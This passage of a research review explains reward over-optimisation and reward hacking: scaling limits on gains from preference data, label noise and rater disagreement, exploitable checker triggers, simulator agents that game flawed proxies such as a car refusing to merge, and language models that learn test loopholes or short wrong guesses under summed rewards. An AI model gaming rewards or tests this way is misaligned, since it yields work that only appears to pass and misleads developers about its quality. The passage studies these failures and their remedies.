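Language models trained this way often assign less probability to both the preferred and the rejected response as training goes on. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become more likely. This helps up to a point. Win rates first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and fell only after the policy had gone further.

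Later studies found the hump in other models. *RePO* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with a threshold that filters out pairs the policy already separates widely enough. On Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, performance peaked at an intermediate threshold. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, calls the patterns in DPO "identical" to those in reinforcement learning, but the curve fits don't support so strong a claim. One partial remedy, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), combines an ensemble with deliberately pessimistic estimates. The paper reports consistent improvements over DPO in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and good results in one with 34 billion.

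More preference data also helps. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) studies models that generate the movements of several agents at once. With half a ranking per training example, drifting from the starting policy made the model worse. With more rankings, the same drift gave better performance, although further drift eventually did harm.

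### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues propose a law for this effect. The largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. They derive it from a simplified model in which a policy picks one response from a large pool. The gold rewards in the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so it earns the average.

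The upper bound has two parts, one of which comes from the limit on KL divergence. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, and shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves this minimum. A policy limited to K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information.

The other half comes from the data:

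1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those is worth the average.
3. Only a fraction p of the compared responses suit the prompt, which leaves about 2pM useful candidates.
4. Even if the comparisons revealed the best candidate exactly, the largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

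The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 allows for falling back on an average response. Both limits hold, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses once reveals their full ranking. The achievable gain then has the same form as the ceiling, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large budgets, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most √2.

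The optimisation budget K should grow like log(pM). Slower growth wastes labels, while faster growth brings no extra gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats, but the rule gives little guidance on the right starting level. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the guaranteed gain stops growing at about 6.7 nats and the upper bound at about 13.3, which correspond to roughly 2,000 and 1.6 million samples in best-of-n.

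The ceiling flattens as K grows but never falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is a calibrated estimate, so the responses it scores highly are worth, on average, exactly what it predicts. But a real reward model overrates some of the responses that a long search finds. The law therefore sets an upper limit on what optimisation can achieve, but it does not explain why the 2022 curves fall.

The experiment tested the role of M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The team then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

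A curve of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 for the three proxies in order of size. For the smallest proxy, R² was only 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line, but it was 0.990 for a curve in log M, too close to the √(log M) result to tell the two apart. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the larger two proxies. The fits were nearly the same when the team replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the 8,192 samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

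The growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500, but log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Another 40% increase would take about 60 billion comparisons.

Optimisation pressure is easier to increase than the amount of preference data. To double K and stay within the rule, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons. But in reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows with about the square of the number of steps, so training for 40% longer doubles K. A developer who scales up training without considering labels will soon have too few, even with a single, perfectly consistent objective.

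Some of the benefit of more data may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, because the team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Another reason for caution is that the team trained no policies and used no human labels. However, the law fitted even though the gold rewards for individual prompts were visibly skewed rather than normally distributed.

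### Random noise

For the noisy runs, the team drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. The same form of curve still fitted, but less closely. With best-of-n, R² fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion proxy and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion one. The largest proxy had no noisy runs. R² measures how well the curve fits, so these figures don't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

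Flipping a third of the labels is also a less severe test than it sounds, because the formula mostly flips labels on pairs with similar scores, where the choice matters least. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of noise directly, on two tasks. An additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

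Random errors do so little damage because they cancel out. In the proof by Aouad and colleagues for noisy labels, a response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Noise pulls every share towards one half, but with enough comparisons the ranking stays the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version. If raters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution is not too oddly shaped, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks responses by their true average value.

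### Judges who really disagree

More data does not fix contradictions that come from a real difference between judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admission. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the 20% gained only 2 points each, mentioning it would lose 0.4 points on average, and the comparisons would still split 80 to 20. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so collecting more of them cannot show which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method of learning from comparisons alone fails in some cases like this.

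The reward model instead learns a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how often it would beat the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair.

The same study measured the effect on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The team trained reward models on each half and on the full dataset, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

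| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the labels produced a compromise. The combined model was much less safe than the one trained on harmlessness, but safer than the one trained on helpfulness and nearly as good as that model at judging helpful answers. The contradictions between the labels did not cause a breakdown. However, these results describe only the preferences of reward models, and the study did not train a policy against them.

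Its proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the labels conflict, and to judge responses by the low end of the range. In one version, using this record of the conflict cut the share of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Taste or an ambiguous request contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made the better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Standard reward models still scored one response clearly higher when annotators disagreed. One model gave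 the preferred response an average lead of 1.22 points in these cases, compared with 1.57 when annotators agreed.

Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can capture such a cycle.

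The way developers combine the judgements affects how much is lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the average user satisfaction each training method achieves with the best that any policy could achieve for a varied group of users. Let b measure how sharply users' choices follow their own preferences. Under a KL limit, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO can both fall short by a factor that grows exponentially with b, even with unlimited comparisons. Without the limit, the worst case grows no faster than b². Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, falls short by a factor of about b/2 at worst, with or without the limit. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases. But the results suggest that the loss comes from reducing different people's preferences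 to one score rather than from the variety of the preferences.

### What a policy can learn to exploit

None of these results shows what happens when a policy trains hard against a contradictory or faulty signal. The closest evidence comes from automatic checkers, which mark answers to mathematics or programming problems right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes checker errors by whether a policy can learn to cause them. Random errors only weaken the signal, because no behaviour can bring them about. For example, a checker that randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal. If errors depend on a feature of the response, such as a keyword, a policy can learn to produce that feature.

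*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how reliably one such error occurred and found that it did far more harm when it was consistent. When a checker accepted every wrong answer that contained the trigger "python", training collapsed. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one run headed for collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the flaw, and the training curve was close to ideal.

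Two flaws together were not always worse than one. In one test, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "Certainly" and also wrongly rejected some answers based on their language. The second flaw pushed the model into answering in Chinese. The model then stopped writing "Certainly", and the only result was a delay.

A policy can exploit only some systematic errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in raters' calibration barely affected reward models, while random label noise gradually degraded them. This is probably because a uniform shift leaves most rankings intact. The errors to worry about are those that consistently favour a kind of response the policy can learn to produce. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a possible example, in which annotators' inconsistent judgements of harm leaned towards permissiveness, so averaging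 over more annotators may not remove the bias.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The law of Aouad and colleagues describes gains that level off. In a closely related model, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically badly unless its proxy reward contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Their theorem covers rewards for outcomes, as opposed to rewards for particular actions, and makes four main assumptions:

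- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowledge of the environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.

"Catastrophic" means falling below a threshold V. The threshold lies between the value of acting with no knowledge, which is useless but harmless, and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To reach V, the proxy must carry at least

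(1/p) × D(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. The number v is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus a margin for its variability. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. It is large when good outcomes are rare. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger, because the proxy must identify enough good outcomes that at least one is within reach.

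If, for illustration, p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so 300,000 of them would fall well short. But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, and under the theorem the information can come from any source, including what a model has learned about human wishes from ordinary text. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

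The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance would often be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances.

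Their third result, "Goldilocks' Law", is that moderate optimisation of some proxy does better than acting with no knowledge, however few bits the designer can supply. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result agrees with the rising part of the 2022 curves. The authors also suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, which would take the system outside the theorem's assumptions. They leave open whether the danger extends to models that stop learning before deployment.

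The two models differ mainly in what they assume about unfamiliar outcomes. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response nobody has judged is, on average, as good as the starting policy's usual output, so over-optimisation wastes effort but can't cause disaster. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome a capable agent has worked to bring about is far worse than the status quo. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing among its own drafts. The second is more plausible for an agent running an electricity grid, which could reduce recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns.

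Neither model puts a fragmented objective at a special disadvantage. Marklund and colleagues apply their bound equally to a count of passed tests, a reward model, a written constitution or a combination of these, because the bound depends on how much information the objective contains, not on how it is arranged. By that standard, a checklist would be safer than a single score if it conveyed more about what the designers want.

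## Larger agents trained on nine wrong rewards

The bound Marklund and colleagues proved treats every kind of mistake in a proxy alike. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared different kinds in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine wrong rewards, trained agents of varying capability on them, and checked whether the more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. Canale's survey of how risks change with scale lists only this study as showing that reward hacking gets worse.

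### Four simulators and four ways to raise capability

The agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error in simulators, and none was a language model. In the traffic simulator, the agent set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among many others that followed a model of human driving. In the pandemic simulator, it tightened, relaxed or maintained social-distancing rules, and had to balance public health, the economy and political cost. A third agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote both the proxy and the true reward for each simulator, so they could measure the true reward directly instead of using a gold model in place of human judgement.

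The researchers made the agents more capable in four ways: they used larger networks, trained them more, gave them finer control over actions, and made their observations less noisy (in the pandemic simulator, by testing more of the population). More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

This leaves open whether size itself causes the harm. A larger network that reaches a higher proxy reward has also optimised harder, so size and optimisation pressure rise together. Gao and colleagues separated the two by comparing policies at equal KL divergence, and found that policy size made almost no difference. Their policies also started as language models that already wrote sensible answers, whereas the agents in the simulators started with no sensible behaviour.

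Two comparisons are harder to attribute to optimisation pressure. In traffic, agents with finer control earned about the same proxy reward as the others but less true reward. In the pandemic simulator, more testing tended to lower the true reward and had no clear effect on the proxy reward.

### The merging car

In the best-known case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward penalises average commute time, because people want short journeys, but the proxy rewards average speed. The self-driving car merges under smaller policies but stops on the slip road under larger ones, because merging would slow the more numerous cars already on the motorway and lower the average speed.

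Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 19 cars are on the motorway and one self-driving car is about to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 keep driving at 25, and the average speed rises to 23.75 even with the stopped car counted as zero. Over a two-kilometre stretch, every car takes 100 seconds if the self-driving car merges. If it stops, the others take only 80 seconds, but once it has waited more than eight minutes, the average journey is longer than if it had merged.

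Standing still is easy, so the smaller policies could presumably have done it. More likely, they never discovered that it earned more reward, but the experiment does not rule out that they were unable to do it.

Average speed is a natural proxy for short commutes. In *Correlated Proxies*, higher speeds are clearly linked to shorter commutes in simulated human driving. The link fails only when cars do something human drivers hardly ever do, such as waiting on a slip road indefinitely, so the failure doesn't show up in data on ordinary traffic.

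The same paper repeats the failure in three of the four simulators, with five random seeds for each setting. In traffic, agents trained on the proxy alone had a median true reward of −57,380. A policy based on a model of human driving scored −2,280, and agents trained on the true reward scored −930. In the pandemic simulator, the corresponding figures were −29.6, −12.3 and −2.7. These experiments did not vary agent size, so they confirm that the proxies are bad but don't show that larger agents do worse. Researchers still use the simulators to test remedies, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), where the blocked slip road appears again, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

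### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three kinds.

- **Wrong weights:** the proxy contains the same considerations as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic reward might penalise harsh acceleration too lightly.
- **A substituted measure:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed for smooth traffic. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error.
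- **Too narrow a scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in only part of the relevant area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Simulator | What was wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
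| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Atari | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Substituted measure | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Substituted measure | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | An added penalty for shooting | Substituted measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Substituted measure | Yes | No |
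| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Yes | Yes |

True reward fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights, in three of the four with a substituted measure, and in the single case with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are far too few to show that wrong weights are the mildest kind of error. If the five falls were spread at random over the nine cases, a given group of four would contain one or none about one time in six. Pan and colleagues also chose the cases rather than sampling them at random, several cases share a simulator, and the result in each depends on how wrong they made the reward.

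At least one entry is also doubtful. The table records no fall for the Atari agent with too little weight on smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues plotted reward against training steps for an Atari agent with wrong weights, the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell. Both results can be correct if the table reflects only the effect of network size, which it may. But if more training counts as more capability, wrong weights did harm in two of four cases, and chance alone would produce a count that low about 40% of the time.

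The traffic case with too small a penalty for acceleration may be doubtful too. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting misbehaving policies by comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one. It includes ten policies trained with wrong weights on the merging road, seven of which are labelled "problematic". That label does not necessarily mean that true reward fell as the agents grew. If it does mean that, the count for wrong weights is three of four, and the difference between the kinds of error almost disappears.

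The categories are loose. Leaving out political cost counts as substituting a different measure, but it could equally count as giving political cost a weight of zero. In the glucose case, the true reward is about cost and the "wrong" one is about the patient's health. *Correlated Proxies* roughly reverses this, with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy, which is closer to what most patients would want.

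### Proxies that leave something out

There is a theoretical reason to expect omissions to do more damage than wrong weights. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several attributes that all draw on the same limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. The true value then starts at 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the optimiser shifts resources towards them. The true value rises at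 first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The true value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Now suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement double weight. The optimiser stops at about 6.3 for each of those two and 3.2 for each of the others, with a true value of 19. This is a little below the best possible and well above the starting point. With weights of ten to one, the result is 15.5, which is worse than doing nothing. In this example a wrong weight does less harm than an omission, but a sufficiently wrong weight is nearly the same thing as one. (Adding rewards together can also go wrong when every one of them is valid.)

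The theorem is more drastic than the example. It states that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level one cares to name, given these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses more of the shared resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, the possible states worth at least a given amount form a compact set, whatever the amount.
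- Some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.
- The proxy increases with every attribute it mentions and never changes, and the optimiser pushes it to its highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.

The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least some amount u. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. The optimiser can give up a little of an attribute the proxy omits and spend the freed resources on one it includes. This raises the proxy score above the highest in the set, so the new state must lie outside the set and be worth less than u. An optimiser that maximises the proxy scores at least as high as this new state, so it also ends up outside the set.

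The theorem depends mainly on the compactness assumption, which requires trade-offs to get worse as they go on. If a unit of well-being could always be exchanged for revenue worth just as much, the optimiser could keep trading forever without lowering the total. Diminishing returns are common enough to make this assumption plausible. The theorem also assumes endless optimisation and an attribute that can keep falling, which are less realistic. It does not establish when the true value starts to fall, or whether a larger agent reaches that point sooner.

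The theorem suggests that coverage matters more than the number of parts in a fragmented objective. A proxy that counts 19 of 20 valued attributes eventually fails, just like a proxy that counts only one. Splitting a score into more parts helps only if the new parts cover something that was missing. The experiments by Pan and colleagues cannot test this because they never varied the number of parts while holding everything else fixed.

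Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two methods can avoid this problem. If the optimiser leaves the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then switch the system off. This second method works only if the optimiser does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. The revised proxy is inconsistent over time, but here it does better than a fixed one.

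### Why small-scale trends can mislead

Developers usually have to predict a large model's behaviour by extrapolating from small models. Canale proves that this can go wrong even when the trend is perfectly smooth. If the effort needed to keep each of several risks below a fixed level grows as a power of model size N, the total effort is a sum of power laws, which gets steeper as N grows unless all the exponents are equal.

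Take the sum

N^0.5 + 0.01 N^1.2.

The local exponent is the percentage by which the sum grows when N grows by 1%. It is the average of the two terms' exponents, 0.5 and 1.2, weighted by each term's share of the total. At N = 1 the second term makes up 1% of the total, and the local exponent is 0.51. The exponent rises to 0.53 at N = 10 and 0.64 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 the second term makes up 56%, and the exponent is 0.89. A single power law fitted to the values at N = 1 and N = 10 would give a total of about 36 at N = 1,000, half the actual 71. At N = 1,000,000 its prediction would be too low by a factor of about 125.

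The proof holds only if every term is positive and every exponent stays fixed. If some risks level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the total instead.

Canale's preprint also contains a toy model in which reward hacking grows faster than average, but Canale chose that growth rate for illustration. Canale did not measure reward hacking, though some of the measured trends do steepen. The exponent for how much it takes to correct risky stated dispositions rises from 0.48 to 0.71 when the fit leaves out models below 3 billion parameters. Canale had not planned this second fit in advance.

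A sudden change is harder to anticipate than a steepening curve. Pan and colleagues report sudden changes, which they call phase transitions, in four of their nine cases. Above some level of capability, the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. In the merging car example, the smaller policies merged every time, so no curve fitted to their results would have predicted that a larger policy would stop merging.

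It is difficult to judge how sudden such changes are from a few model sizes, and a single training run can create a false jump. In Canale's measurements, the effort needed to correct flattery seemed to rise sharply at 72 billion parameters, based on only one run at that size. Two more runs with different random seeds showed no such rise.

An experiment with language models raises the same difficulty. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward. The tests had three loopholes. One let a program pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The team counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and less than 10% on the complete set. By the end of training, the hack rate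 was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as "threshold-like", but three points fit a smooth S-shaped rise just as well. Larger models did exploit a flawed reward more often under the same training budget. Current coding agents generally seem to show the opposite trend, with stronger models having smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench* (2026).

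Beigi and colleagues also looked for an early warning of hacking. At intervals during training, they showed the model solutions that passed the proxy tests without solving the problem. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. The 14-billion-parameter model began to answer all three questions clearly for more than 35% of the solutions about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent. This measure could help developers monitor a large model during training. It would have been much less useful for predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 10% by the end of its training.

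## Adding several rewards into one score

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested directly whether splitting a reward into parts does harm, which the simulator experiments could not show. They trained a language model on correctness alone and copies of it on correctness plus a second reward, using the same data and number of steps. They also kept the two rewards fixed and changed only the rule for combining them.

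A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on correctness, was given the problem of finding the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. It worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, the same model incorrectly answered 1 and showed no working. Each reward accurately measured its intended target, and developers may well want answers that are both correct and short.

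### Why a sum can favour the wrong answer

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model of one prompt. Each reward is either 0 or 1, and the policy has three options:

- A useless response earns neither reward.
- A short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η.
- A worked solution earns both rewards with probability η. When it does not, it is too long to earn the brevity reward, and it is correct with probability ρ.

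Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The worked solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess 10%. But the guess scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 on average, while the worked solution scores 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01, because brevity is certain and correctness is not. The difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1.

The theorem covers every symmetric aggregation rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the two rewards swap places. The rule must also give more credit for one reward than for none, and no less for two than for one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO then moves all the probability to the short guess, whatever policy it starts from. The proof has four steps:

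1. The guess and the worked solution are equally likely to earn both rewards, so those cases cancel out.
2. In the remaining cases, the guess always earns one reward. The worked solution earns one with probability ρ and otherwise earns none.
3. A symmetric rule gives the same credit for either reward, so the guess never does worse and sometimes does better.
4. GRPO trains on each response's reward as standardised within its group, called the advantage. A higher reward never lowers a response's advantage, so the guess has the higher average advantage at every stage and eventually takes over.

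Guessing can come to dominate slowly, in a way that is hard to predict from early training. Li and colleagues computed the course of training with the probabilities above, starting from a policy that guesses 5% of the time and writes worked solutions 45% of the time. Worked solutions became more common at first, but guessing then overtook them and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem describes the average update, without the randomness of real training, and its policy consists of three probabilities. It also holds η and ρ fixed. A real language model gets better at solving problems and may learn to write short correct solutions, but none of the three options allows for this.

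A single score that gave the same totals would fail in the same way, because the guess would still get a higher average total. But splitting the reward into parts makes the mistake easier to miss, since a developer who checks each part separately will find nothing wrong.

Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If they really valued brevity as much as correctness, the guess would be the right choice. If correctness is worth w_P to them and brevity a smaller amount, w_A, the guess is a failure only when ρ × w_P exceeds w_A. In the example above, if w_P is 0.9 and w_A is 0.1, the guess is worth 0.19 and the worked solution 0.83.

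### Why a small weight may not help

An obvious remedy is to give brevity a small weight. Under GRPO, this fails on prompts where the policy never finds a correct answer. Take a group of eight responses in which none is correct and one is short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. Their mean is 0.0125 and their standard deviation is about 0.033, so the short response has an advantage of

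(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 ≈ 2.65.

If brevity has a weight of 0.5, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165. Both are five times as large as before, so the advantage is still 2.65. In general, when K of n responses earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each of the K has an advantage of √((n − K)/K), because the size of the reward cancels out.

The weight does matter once the group contains a correct response. Suppose one response is correct but long, one is short but wrong, and the other six score zero. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct response has an advantage of about 2.63 and the short one about −0.08. With equal weights, both have an advantage of about 1.73. A small weight for brevity therefore protects the model only on prompts it can already solve some of the time.

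Groups without a correct answer are common early in training. At the start, 6.8% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts on held-out problems were correct. If every problem were equally hard for the model, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. The actual share is higher because problems vary in difficulty.

Li and colleagues also computed which weights are safe in their model when no response can earn both rewards. If a worked solution succeeds at least 75% of the time, any weight for brevity below the weight for correctness is safe. At a 50% success rate, the weight for brevity must be below about 0.5 or 0.3 times the weight for correctness, depending on the starting policy. At 20%, even a thousandth of the weight for correctness is too much. No single weight is therefore safe for every prompt in a mixture of easy and hard ones.

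Their own remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. The combined reward is

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P is the correctness reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward (here brevity), and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then settles on the worked solution from any starting policy, as long as worked solutions sometimes succeed and η is below 1.

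### Tests in mathematics and programming

The main experiments used difficult mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the brevity test, the auxiliary reward went to any response shorter than 200 tokens. In the negative-answer test, it went to any response whose final answer was negative, to imitate a faulty grader. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

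| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Constrained training | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
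| Auxiliary credit only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, adding a brevity reward to the correctness reward cut pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.220 and the average response from 310 tokens to 9. Making the brevity reward depend on correctness kept pass@4 at 0.581 and still shortened responses by 44%. Both cases used the same models, data and two rewards, so the difference came from how the rewards were combined.

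The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.076, well below the model that had learned to guess. Its responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The tight limit made the correctness reward unusually hard to earn at the start of training, which is the condition under which the theory predicts trouble.

If the score is the smaller of the two rewards, it is 1 only when a response earns both. A short wrong answer gets no credit, so the theorem does not apply, but this score also failed in the brevity test. By the end of training, bare guesses were right about 12% of the time on the smaller model and 20% on the larger one. Before training, less than 1% of responses were short and correct, and guessing was presumably the easiest way to increase that share.

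The team found the same pattern in programming. It rewarded programs for passing all tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Adding the two rewards with equal weight lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, while making the speed reward depend on correctness gave 0.595. When the team set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately and solved nothing.

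Adding both auxiliary rewards did little more damage than adding only the worse one. The 4-billion-parameter model got 1.8% of single attempts right when trained on the sum of rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, compared with 3.4% for correctness plus negative answers and 20.7% for correctness plus brevity. When the auxiliary rewards were gated on correctness, all three rewards together gave 45.2%, not far below the 50.3% for correctness alone. In these tests, the number of rewards mattered much less than whether the policy could earn the easy ones without solving the problem.

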